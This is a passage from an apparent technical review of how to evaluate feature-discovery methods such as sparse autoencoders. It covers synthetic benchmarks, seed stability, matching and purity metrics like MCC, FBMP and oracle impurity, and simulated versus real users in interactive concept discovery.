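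None of the five types of sparse autoencoder, each trained on 200 million samples, fully recovered the concepts. The best was the Matryoshka type, whose training requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 512, and so on. Its latents reached an average F1 of about 0.88 as detectors of their closest true concepts. Logistic regressions trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common concepts reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract.

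The F1 of 0.88 is also easier to reach than it seems, because it is averaged over latents rather than true concepts. Each latent is paired with the closest concept, so a concept that no latent resembles doesn't lower the score. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that those trained on real language models also have fewer latents than there are concepts, so they could match at most a quarter of the true concepts. Two latents may also share a concept, so the benchmark separately scores how many different concepts the latents cover.

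Tests with the generator also show that reconstruction error is a poor proxy for finding the true concepts. The Matryoshka type reconstructed the activations badly. The matching pursuit type, which chooses its active latents one after another, reconstructed them best, but its latents matched the true concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its concept scores fell, apparently because it used the accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

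Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. Its concepts are linear directions by construction, which is the case sparse autoencoders were designed for, so a type of autoencoder that fails here is unlikely to work on a real network. Success would be much weaker evidence about how it would do on a real network, because nobody knows how many concepts a real network has or how strongly they are correlated.

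These settings can decide whether a method appears to work. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a simpler generator without trees, also in 768 dimensions, and varied the number of true directions. With 3,072 equally common directions, a standard type of autoencoder recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288, the average was 0.18. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why earlier synthetic studies disagreed. Their own method, which optimises the strengths separately for each input instead of predicting them in one step, came close to perfect recovery in all 16 settings tested.

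### Whether a real network has one true set

A real network may not have a single correct list of concepts to recover. If it did, and sparse autoencoders could find it, two training runs on the same activations should return the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents one to one and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

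The two runs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent of their 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

One explanation is that a network has a large stock of true features and each run finds a random part of it. The Pythia results rule out the simplest version, in which every feature is equally likely to be found. If every latent had a 42 percent chance of turning up in another run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight other runs that Paulo and Belrose trained, but about 35 percent were. So some latents turn up reliably and others almost never do. The rare ones may capture real features that are seldom found,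 or they may be products of a particular run, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

Part of the instability comes from the method. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. An older type of autoencoder was also more stable than the newer one used for the main results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

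Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a true set may still exist. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of a few directions, at most K, from a large dictionary, and that the directions are distinct enough for the active ones to be identified. They prove that if the inputs also cover the possible combinations richly enough, this dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. No other dictionary that describes the activations exactly can use fewer active directions per input, and one with fewer entries must use at least twice as many for some inputs. They call the entries of this dictionary atoms.

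They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better if the two sometimes occur apart.

The theorem does not show that real networks satisfy the assumption, but a second theorem makes the theory testable. If the number of active latents is set correctly, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common atoms, and a larger one should recover those and more. Recovery of rare atoms is not guaranteed, so runs are expected to disagree somewhat. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

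The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger sizes.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched across pairs of datasets. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median match rate was 1 percent and the maximum was 15 percent, so similarity between the datasets alone probably doesn't explain the matches.

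Earlier work had found that a broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary and disappears. The theory's last prediction is that the broad latent returns once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. For example, in a dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for "begins with a" fired on 96 percent of the inputs beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents it fired on 24 percent, because a separate "ab" latent covered the rest, and with 131,072 it was back at 95 percent. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active latents, so the splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly.

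These results contradict Paulo and Belrose's less than they seem to. The 70 percent is for a small dictionary, whose latents should mostly capture common features, while the 30 percent is for all the latents of a very large one. Paulo and Belrose also required latents to match in both the encoder and the decoder. But the tests don't confirm the theory in detail. The theorem guarantees stability only for a share of latents that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Under plausible frequencies that share is far below 70 percent, so something else must explain much of the stability. Both models also produce embeddings of whole texts, which may be organised differently from the inner layers of a chatbot.

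Cammarata treats the neurons themselves as the natural units, so finding the true features does not require training a second network whose results depend on a seed. Part of the case comes from retraining InceptionV1, an early image model known for its cat-and-car neuron. The original model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

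Cammarata also suggests that some neurons still seem mixed because they branch out from their original concept during training. One neuron at first detected the letter pair "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call them unrelated.

Neurons exist regardless of the evaluator's method, so the evaluator knows which units to examine in a given network, but not which concepts they represent. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons that represent only one thing depends on what counts as "one thing" and on whether weak activations count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues give some reason to concentrate on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a language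 model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. An evaluator who uses neurons as ground truth must still choose an activation cut-off and describe each neuron, and both choices affect the score.

### Agreement between runs as a substitute

When the true concepts of a network are unknown, an evaluator can still measure whether independent runs give similar results. Choi and colleagues tested this measure on synthetic data, where they could compare agreement between runs with recovery of the true concepts. Methods that gave consistent results across seeds had usually found the true dictionary. Across methods and settings, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the activation strengths.

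But agreement between runs does not prove that the concepts are true, as Choi and colleagues point out, because runs of the same method share its biases. In *Sparse but Wrong*, described earlier, an autoencoder with too few active latents got a lower error by mixing concepts that tend to occur together, and mixing them lowers the error whatever the seed. If smokers in the hospital's records nearly always cough, ten runs may all return "smokes or coughs", and their perfect agreement would show only that the method is consistent. The correlations also come from data made up of linear directions, with results ranging from almost no recovery to almost complete recovery. They are therefore little help in choosing between two methods when the runs of each agree fairly well on a real network.

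Duplicates can inflate agreement too. Choi and colleagues tested their method on an image model without the penalty that keeps active directions apart. Agreement between seeds rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were duplicates, compared with one in the full method. Many copies of the same few features are easy to match with features in another run. An evaluator should therefore remove duplicates before measuring agreement, and check that the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in one widely used collection had started from the same seed, which could make features from different layers look more alike than they are.

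Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two runs return different lists, at least one list is incomplete or wrong. Comparing runs is therefore a useful way to reject a method, but a method whose runs agree still needs a test with known concepts.

### "Smokes" or "has quit smoking"

After choosing the kind of truth, an evaluator still has to decide how specific the concepts should be. In the example above, suppose the list of true concepts contains "has ever smoked", and a method returns two features, "smokes now" and "has quit smoking". These agree with the listed concept for 85 and 60 percent of patients, respectively. If a match requires 90 percent agreement, recall is zero out of one and precision is zero out of two. Yet the method has lost no information, because a patient has ever smoked exactly when one of the two features is present.

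The reverse error is more serious. If the list contains the two narrow concepts and the method returns only "has ever smoked", no rule can recover which patients still smoke, and the nurse can't tell whom to offer help with quitting. A score that treats splitting and merging as equally bad doesn't reflect this difference. But splitting also gives a person more features to review, each based on fewer examples.

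The right level of detail for a concept is not always clear from the data. In an image model, Choi and colleagues found one direction for golden retrievers in a small dictionary and six related ones in a larger dictionary, including directions for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Cammarata reports something similar for neurons: a network with more room has several neurons for different kinds of car instead of one for all cars. Skirzyński and colleagues let the evaluator choose whether to label a robot's feet as pointed or flat, or as one of ten shapes. If the robot's type depends only on whether its feet are pointed, the coarse concept is the true one in the sense that it determines the type, but a person looking at the robots might well list the ten shapes.

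An evaluator can list both broad and narrow concepts instead of choosing one level, provided the relations between them are right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for such a hierarchy. The central one is that a narrow concept implies the broad one above it. By this rule, "smokes" and "has quit smoking" both belong under "has ever smoked", and neither belongs under the other because they can't both be true of a person at once.

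Sparse autoencoders often break the rule through feature absorption, in which a broad latent is inactive when a narrower one is active. Suppose one latent begins as "has ever smoked" and another as "has quit smoking". Because the second already accounts for former smokers, training may leave the first active only for current smokers. A person looking at its examples would then label it "smokes now" instead of "has ever smoked". Grandien and colleagues test for absorption by measuring how often the broad latent is active when the narrow one is. In autoencoders trained on images, they found a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but absorption systematically damaged them. In a milder form of absorption, the broad latent grew weaker as the narrow one grew stronger.

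Nested concepts also make directions harder to compare. Peng and colleagues show that if a narrow concept never occurs without the broad one, part of the broad direction can be subtracted from the narrow one and added back by raising the broad concept's strength. This changes neither the activations nor the inputs on which each concept is active. For nested concepts, an evaluator should therefore compare when the features are active rather than rely on the angles between their directions.

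The evaluator should choose the level of detail based on the intended use, before seeing any discovered features. Otherwise, they could count "has quit smoking" as a match for "smokes" when their preferred method returns it, but as an error when a rival method does.

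## Matching discovered features to true concepts and scoring the match

Once the list of true concepts is fixed, the evaluator has to decide which discovered feature counts as which concept. The evaluator chooses a similarity measure, which features may pair with which concepts, and a threshold or an average, then reports how many concepts the method found separately from how pure its features are. Each choice can change which method wins, so the evaluator should fix all of them in advance, along with the level of detail.

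### How similar a feature is to a concept

In the hospital example, 400 of the 1,000 patients smoke, 420 cough and 360 do both. The feature "has a cough" is a candidate match for "smokes", with a concept accuracy of 90 percent.

The evaluator can also treat the feature as a detector of the concept. Its precision P is the share of coughing patients who smoke (360 of 420, or 0.86), and its recall R is the share of smokers who cough (360 of 400, or 0.90). The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is 0.88. The correlation between the two yes/no columns is 0.79. With a threshold of 0.85, the cough feature would match by accuracy or F1 but not by correlation.

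Accuracy is a poor choice for rare concepts. If 20 of the 1,000 patients live in a care home, a feature that is always "no" agrees with this concept for 98 percent of patients, and so does a feature that picks out ten of the residents and ten other people. Their F1 scores are 0 and 0.5. Similarly, the supervised classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for comparison had a mean accuracy of 0.9998 but an F1 of 0.974. F1 is misleading for very common concepts. If 90 percent of inputs have a concept, a feature that is always "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 despite carrying no information. Correlation is safer in both cases, because a feature that never varies can't correlate with anything.

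If the true concepts are known directions, as in synthetic activations, the evaluator can instead compare them with the discovered features by cosine similarity.

### Which features may match which concepts

Suppose there are three true concepts, A, B and C, and a method returns four features with these correlations:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| f2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
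| f3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Feature f2 is nearly a duplicate of f1, and f3 is a mixture of B and C.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) usually allows each feature to match only one concept and each concept only one feature. (It is unrelated to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which has the same abbreviation.) With K concepts and L features,

MCC = (1/min(K, L)) · max Σ |r(concept, feature)|,

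where the sum runs over the pairs in an assignment and the maximum is over all one-to-one assignments. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. Here it pairs A with f1, B with f3 and C with f4, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.60. Pairing C with f3 and B with f2 would give only 0.57. The formula uses absolute values, so a feature for "doesn't smoke" counts as a perfect match for "smokes".

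The alternative is to match each concept to its nearest feature, even if that feature is already matched to another concept. The average is then (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines MCC this way, so readers need to check which rule a paper's MCC uses.

A match counts toward concept recall and precision if its similarity reaches a threshold, here 0.5. To compute precision under the nearest-match rule, the evaluator also matches each feature to its nearest concept.

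| | One-to-one | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Concept recall | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Concept precision | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| F1 of recall and precision | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The nearest-match rule counts both B and C as found through f3, although a person looking at f3 could not tell which of the two is present. The one-to-one rule assigns f3 to B, which leaves C with the weak f4.

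The one-to-one rule instead counts the duplicate, f2, as an error in the precision, despite its correlation of 0.8, because f1 is already matched to A. But the MCC would still be 0.60 without f2. As long as there are at least as many features as concepts, adding more features can only raise the MCC or leave it unchanged, even if they are useless.

Dividing by the smaller of K and L can also reward a method for returning fewer features. A method that returned only f1 would have an MCC of 0.90 and beat the method that returned all four. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show that, in the extreme case, a representation that keeps one of ten true factors exactly and drops the other nine has an MCC of 1.0. Dividing by the number of concepts instead would give f1 alone a score of 0.30.

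Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report uniqueness. They match each feature to its nearest concept, then divide the number of different concepts matched by the number of features. In the example, f1 and f2 both match A, and f4 matches C. Since f3 is equally close to B and C, uniqueness is 3/4 if the program happens to match f3 to B and 2/4 if it matches f3 to C.

The threshold matters as much as the rule. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 lowers recall to 1 of 3 under both rules. An average avoids the need to choose a threshold, but an average of 0.60 could come from three mediocre matches or, as here, from a good one, a mixed one and a near miss. Reporting recall at several thresholds along with the average is safer.

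### Chance matches and correlated concepts

With enough features, some will resemble a concept by chance. If a feature is pure noise, its correlation with a concept over n inputs typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. The best of m such features will have a correlation of very roughly √(2 ln(m)/n), which is about 0.20 for 4,096 features and 400 inputs. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, with half as many features as inputs, random numbers reached an MCC of 0.83.

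They warn against trusting an MCC when there is more than one feature for every ten inputs. This is only a rough guide. By the same formula, 4,096 features and 40,000 inputs give a chance correlation of only about 0.02, even though they just exceed that ratio. It is better to measure the chance level directly, by scoring the same number of random features on the same inputs, and report it next to the real score.

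Correlated concepts also inflate the MCC. Suppose one feature is two parts concept A and one part concept B, and another is the reverse. If A and B have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, each feature's correlation with its main concept is (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ). The MCC is 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated, 0.94 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9, although the features mix the concepts in the same proportions each time. Joshi and colleagues prove that for a typical mixture of this kind, the MCC approaches 1 as the concepts become perfectly correlated.

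For correlated concepts they recommend R², the share of a concept's variance that a weighted sum of all the features can explain. But *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains that R² checks recovery only up to linear mixing. The mixtures "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" would therefore get a perfect R². For features that a person is supposed to read one at a time, it makes more sense to keep a one-to-one score and change the test inputs. For example, if smokers and non-smokers in the test set cough equally often, "has a cough" no longer correlates with "smokes".

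### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes a single concept is split across several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with concepts whose labels anyone can check, such as "starts with L". In one sparse autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". They detect such splits by training a classifier on only the best k latents and increasing k by one each time. If F1 jumps between k = 1 and k = 2, the concept is probably split in two.

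A split like this is easy to interpret once noticed. Absorption, in which a broad latent does not activate when a narrower one does, is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four artificial concepts with perpendicular directions. When the concepts were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one concept a narrower case of another. The broad concept was active in 25 percent of samples, and the narrow one was active in 5 percent, always together with the broad one.

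The autoencoder now used a single latent for both concepts whenever the narrow one was present. This is sparser than using two and reconstructs the activations just as well. The broad latent kept the right direction but was active in only 20 of the 25 percent of samples where it should have been. The narrow latent was active at the right times, but its direction was the sum of the two concepts' directions. The scores that follow from this depend on the measure of similarity:

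| | Cosine with the true direction | F1 as a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Broad latent | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Narrow latent | 0.71 | 1.00 |

An evaluator would fault the narrow latent when comparing only directions and the broad latent when comparing only activity.

The same thing happens in real language models. In another of the Gemma autoencoders, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not respond to the word "short", while a separate latent for "short" did. Setting that second latent to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from it, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" evidently carried the information about the first letter in place of the "starts with S" latent.

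Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders tested. An F1 of 0.81 doesn't reveal it, because random errors could produce the same score. The evaluator has to check whether the misses are concentrated in particular words or groups of patients.

### Matching one concept to several latents

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) handles splitting by letting a concept match a small group of latents. Its procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), builds the group one latent at a time.

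1. It treats a latent as active on an image if its value is above zero, and takes the concept's presence from human annotations. The target is the set of images that have the concept.
2. It picks the latent that best fits the target.
3. It removes from the target all the images on which this latent is active, and looks for the latent that best fits what is left.
4. It counts the group as active on an image if any of its latents is active there.
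5. It stops when another latent would not improve the group's F1 for the whole concept, or when the group reaches a set limit, usually three.

For the fit in step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend the F0.5 score, 1.25·PR/(0.25·P + R), which gives more weight to precision than F1 does. A latent with low recall is acceptable because later latents can cover the cases it misses, but they can't remove its false positives.

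In the earlier example, the true concept was "has ever smoked" (550 patients), and the method returned "smokes now" (400) and "has quit smoking" (150). "Smokes now" alone has an F1 of 0.84. FBMP picks it first, removes those 400 patients from the target, and then picks "has quit smoking", which exactly matches the remaining 150, so the group's F1 is 1.0.

Removing the explained images at each step is important. With one autoencoder of 2,048 latents trained on photographs of everyday scenes, groups of up to ten latents chosen by FBMP scored 0.40 above chance. Groups of the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores scored only 0.16, presumably because many latents were redundant or added false alarms.

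Klotz and colleagues average F1 over all concepts and subtract the chance level, which is the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The chance level rises steadily with dictionary size, so without this correction larger autoencoders would look better than they are.

FBMP can only combine latents with "or". Klotz and colleagues motivate it with a "striped belly" concept split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. But the group "stripes or belly" would also be active for a striped wing or a plain belly, so FBMP cannot recover this concept from those two latents. It can recover a concept split into subtypes, such as current and former smokers, but not one split into components. It also lets a latent join several concepts' groups, so it can hide a mixed feature like f3, just as the nearest-match rule does.

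### Checking a match with edited images

A latent may match the concept "sports ball" only because it responds to tennis courts. Klotz and colleagues found a latent whose four most activating images all showed tennis scenes, but one contained no visible ball. To test for this, they used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one property. The model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or removed one kind of object from a scene. Filtering left 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

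Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched groups respond to the edit. For each pair, a group gets +1 if it becomes active after the edit, −1 if it becomes inactive and 0 if it doesn't change. The score is the average for the added attribute's group minus the average for the removed attribute's group. Suppose the "spotted" group switches on in 60 percent of pairs and off in 10 percent, while the "solid" group switches off in 40 percent and on in 10 percent. The averages are 0.5 and −0.3, so the TAPAScore is 0.8. The two datasets' scores are not directly comparable, because the best possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove attributes.

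Klotz and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, on the internal representations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Allowing groups always gave better matches than one-to-one matching, but on CLIP every autoencoder still scored well below classifiers trained on the concept labels. TAPAScore was nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations, as it should be.

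Larger dictionaries often improved the match without improving the response to edits. For the TopK type, the match with bird attributes in CLIP kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the scenes, TAPAScore also declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are best, but the evidence comes mostly from CLIP. With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and for the Matryoshka type on birds, TAPAScore was highest in the largest dictionaries.

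A good match did not reliably predict a good TAPAScore either. Across autoencoders, match quality and TAPAScore were positively correlated for birds, but for scenes the correlation was close to zero with FBMP and negative with one-to-one matching.

People checked the edited images in every scene pair, but only in the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged, and up to about 10 percent of the remaining bird pairs may contain errors. This may partly explain why groups for attributes that the edits were not meant to change switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds, compared with 12 percent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider both figures low, but 21 percent is high for a test of whether latents respond selectively.

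Rare concepts remain a problem for this approach. For example, very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most activated the group matched to this concept showed a bird with them.

### Measuring purity

Research on disentangled representations produced several scores that directly measure whether a feature contains information about other concepts. None of the scores discussed so far does this.

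The DCI scores start with a classifier that predicts each concept from all the features, and record how important each feature is for each concept. If p_ij is the share of feature i's importance that goes to concept j, and there are K concepts, the disentanglement of feature i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij · log_K(p_ij).

A feature that is important for only one concept has a disentanglement score of 1. With three concepts, a feature equally important for two of them scores 0.37, and one equally important for all three scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept's importance across the features, so it falls when a concept is split across several features. Informativeness is how well the classifier predicts the concepts.

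Mueller and colleagues computed these scores for sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Sparse autoencoders had high disentanglement but low completeness. Most latents responded to only one concept, but it generally took about ten latents to predict a concept as well as possible. Despite the high disentanglement, when they artificially activated the latent that best matched one concept, the model's representation of unrelated concepts often changed too, so the latents did not reliably allow separate control of the concepts.

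For each concept, the mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information the best feature gives about it than the second-best does. If we used the correlations in the matrix above in place of mutual information, the gap would be 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. A is the best-recovered concept but gets the lowest score because f2 duplicates f1. MIG also fails to detect the mixture in f3.

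Researchers in this field hoped to find the true properties without any labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Any set of independent properties can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways that give the mixtures the same joint distribution as the originals. For example, if two independent properties follow standard bell curves, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A method given only the inputs can't determine which pair is the true one.

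Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods and found no way to identify the good ones without labels. In interactive feature discovery, the user's answers are a kind of label, so the theorem does not rule out recovering the true concepts. It does imply that any such recovery depends on those answers or on assumptions such as sparsity.

Older purity scores also miss impurities in the exact value of a feature. Suppose a model's value for "smokes" is 0.96 for smokers who live with others and 0.99 for smokers who live alone, while for non-smokers it is 0.01 for those who live with others and 0.04 for those who live alone. Rounding these values to yes or no always gives the right answer, but the exact values also reveal who lives alone.

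Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, designed the oracle impurity score to detect this. For every pair of concepts i and j, they train a small network to predict concept j from the model's value for concept i. They measure the result by AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a random input with the concept above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then do the same with the true labels of concept i in place of the model's values. If π̂ and π are the two resulting tables of AUCs and there are k concepts, the score is

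OIS = (2/k) · √(Σ_ij (π̂_ij − π_ij)²).

The impurity score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the smoking example, the model's value for "smokes" predicts "lives alone" with an AUC of 1, while the true smoking status predicts it with an AUC of 0.5. If the other three entries agree, the score is (2/2) · 0.5 = 0.5. Comparing against the true labels also keeps correlated concepts from counting as impure merely because one predicts the other.

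To test the oracle impurity score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a pure and an impure version of five concepts. In the impure version, the exact value of each concept also encoded the other four, much as in the smoking example. The MIG was 99.93 percent for both versions, and DCI disentanglement fell only from 99.99 to 99.50 percent, while the oracle impurity score rose from 4.7 to 22.6 percent.

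They also found that training with concept labels does not guarantee purity. Concept whitening, which uses such labels, produced concepts at least as impure as those of methods trained without them.

Their niche impurity score is meant to detect information spread over several features. For each concept, it leaves out the features that correlate with it above some cut-off, measures how well the remaining ones predict the concept, and averages over cut-offs. In the models compared in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose, when it should have risen. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still presents both scores as effective measures of concept quality.

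Both impurity scores also depend only on the concept values and the labels, not on how the model produced those values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows that a model can have low impurity scores even when it predicts a concept from the wrong part of the image. For example, a model that always predicts a bird's beak colour correctly from its wings could have low impurity scores until it is tested on birds with unusual beaks.

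## Simulating users, testing real ones and counting their feedback

The matching scores described so far are computed on a fixed set of features. In an interactive method, those features also depend on who answered the questions and how many answers they gave. If one psychiatrist accepts "type II diabetes" as a sign of "overweight" and another rejects it, the same algorithm will return different lists. An evaluator should therefore report the algorithm, the answerer and the feedback budget alongside any concept accuracy.

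### Building a simulated user

A simulated user needs a rule for answering questions from the true concepts. When asked whether a code belongs to a concept, as in Lage and Doshi-Velez's study, the program checks the concept's true list of codes. When asked whether a patient has the concept, it returns the recorded value. When asked whether a latent represents "anxiety", it can answer yes if the latent's F1 for that concept exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. The evaluator can then repeat a session hundreds of times, which would be impractical with a clinician.

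The simplest simulated user has perfect knowledge of every concept, uses the evaluator's exact definitions, never contradicts itself or says "I don't know", and is as careful on the last question as on the first. Real people differ in all these ways, so its scores are usually closer to a best case than to a forecast of results with real users.

A simulated user's answers should not come from the data that trained the method. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019) builds its simulator from separate question-and-answer data. The simulator samples answers according to how often they occur in that data, so they vary somewhat as people's do. But the same simulator was used to train the policy that chooses the questions and to help evaluate it, so the policy may have adapted to patterns in the simulator's answers. The study also included a test with people, which guards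 against this.

Replaying recorded human answers is a compromise between simulating users and testing real ones. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, asked people which words would help to sort documents by topic, then replayed their judgments whenever the algorithm proposed a word. This keeps people's real mistakes and still allows many repetitions. However, the replay rejects every word that a person never saw, including some that the person would have accepted.

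### Adding mistakes

Researchers usually make simulated users imperfect by reversing some of their answers. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025), a software-testing study, used error rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent. *Information-Theoretic Active Learning for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (2018) sets one probability that the user answers and another that the answer is wrong. All the methods it compared did worse with imperfect users than with a perfect one.

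The effect of user error on the final list depends on what share of the proposed codes belong to the concept. Suppose a method proposes 40 codes, of which 10 belong, and the user is wrong 10 percent of the time. The user rejects one of the 10 true codes and accepts three of the 30 false ones, so a quarter of the final list is wrong. If 30 of the 40 codes had belonged, the list would contain 27 true codes and one false one.

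Measured recall also depends on how the errors are distributed across concepts. Suppose a simulated clinician answers ten questions about each of four concepts and gets four of the 40 wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 90 percent of the answers about each concept are right. If all four concern "anxiety", 60 percent of the answers about anxiety are right and 100 percent of the others are. An evaluator who counts a concept as recovered when at least 80 percent of its answers are right would report a recall of 4 of 4 for the evenly spread errors and 3 of 4 for the concentrated ones. With a threshold of 95 percent, the recalls would be 0 of 4 and 3 of 4. The evaluator should therefore test both patterns at the same average error rate.

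Concentrated errors are also harder to correct. If a user makes independent random errors 10 percent of the time, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8 percent. But a clinician who thinks diabetes drugs are a sign of being overweight will give the same wrong answer three times. *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023) mentions earlier simulations in which the answerer errs on inputs where the model has low confidence. This is a demanding test, because many interactive methods ask about those inputs.

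Some algorithms include an assumption about how reliable the user is. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) keeps this assumed noise separate from the noise in the simulated answers. An evaluator should vary the noise in the answers without adjusting the assumption to match, since nobody will know a real psychiatrist's error rate in advance. A small pilot with real people can supply plausible rates. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) recommends that simulated users match observed behaviour but differ from one another, so a single average error rate is not enough.

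### What people find and what they recognise

In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could find deliberately planted concepts. They skewed a set of cat and dog photographs so that, for example, cages appeared more often with cats and grass with dogs, then trained an image classifier on them. Eleven participants looked for these associations using ESCAPE, a visual tool for comparing groups of errors and defining concepts. Another eleven had only a table of the classifier's errors and a list of images.

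| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the plain tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cage and cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass and dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person and dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object and cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39. The recall is close to the 22 of 55 possible discoveries made with ESCAPE, but it describes a typical individual. Together, the eleven ESCAPE users found four of the five associations, so pooling several people's answers can raise recall considerably, though it also pools their false alarms. The two associations that almost everyone missed were the weakest. Precision is harder to interpret because participants in the two groups also named concepts such as triangular ears and tongues. If such a concept affected the classifier,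 counting it as an error would make precision too low.

The groups were small. The differences for cages and grass have p-values of about 0.03 and 0.02 in Fisher's exact test, so neither would meet the 0.01 threshold set by a simple correction for five comparisons.

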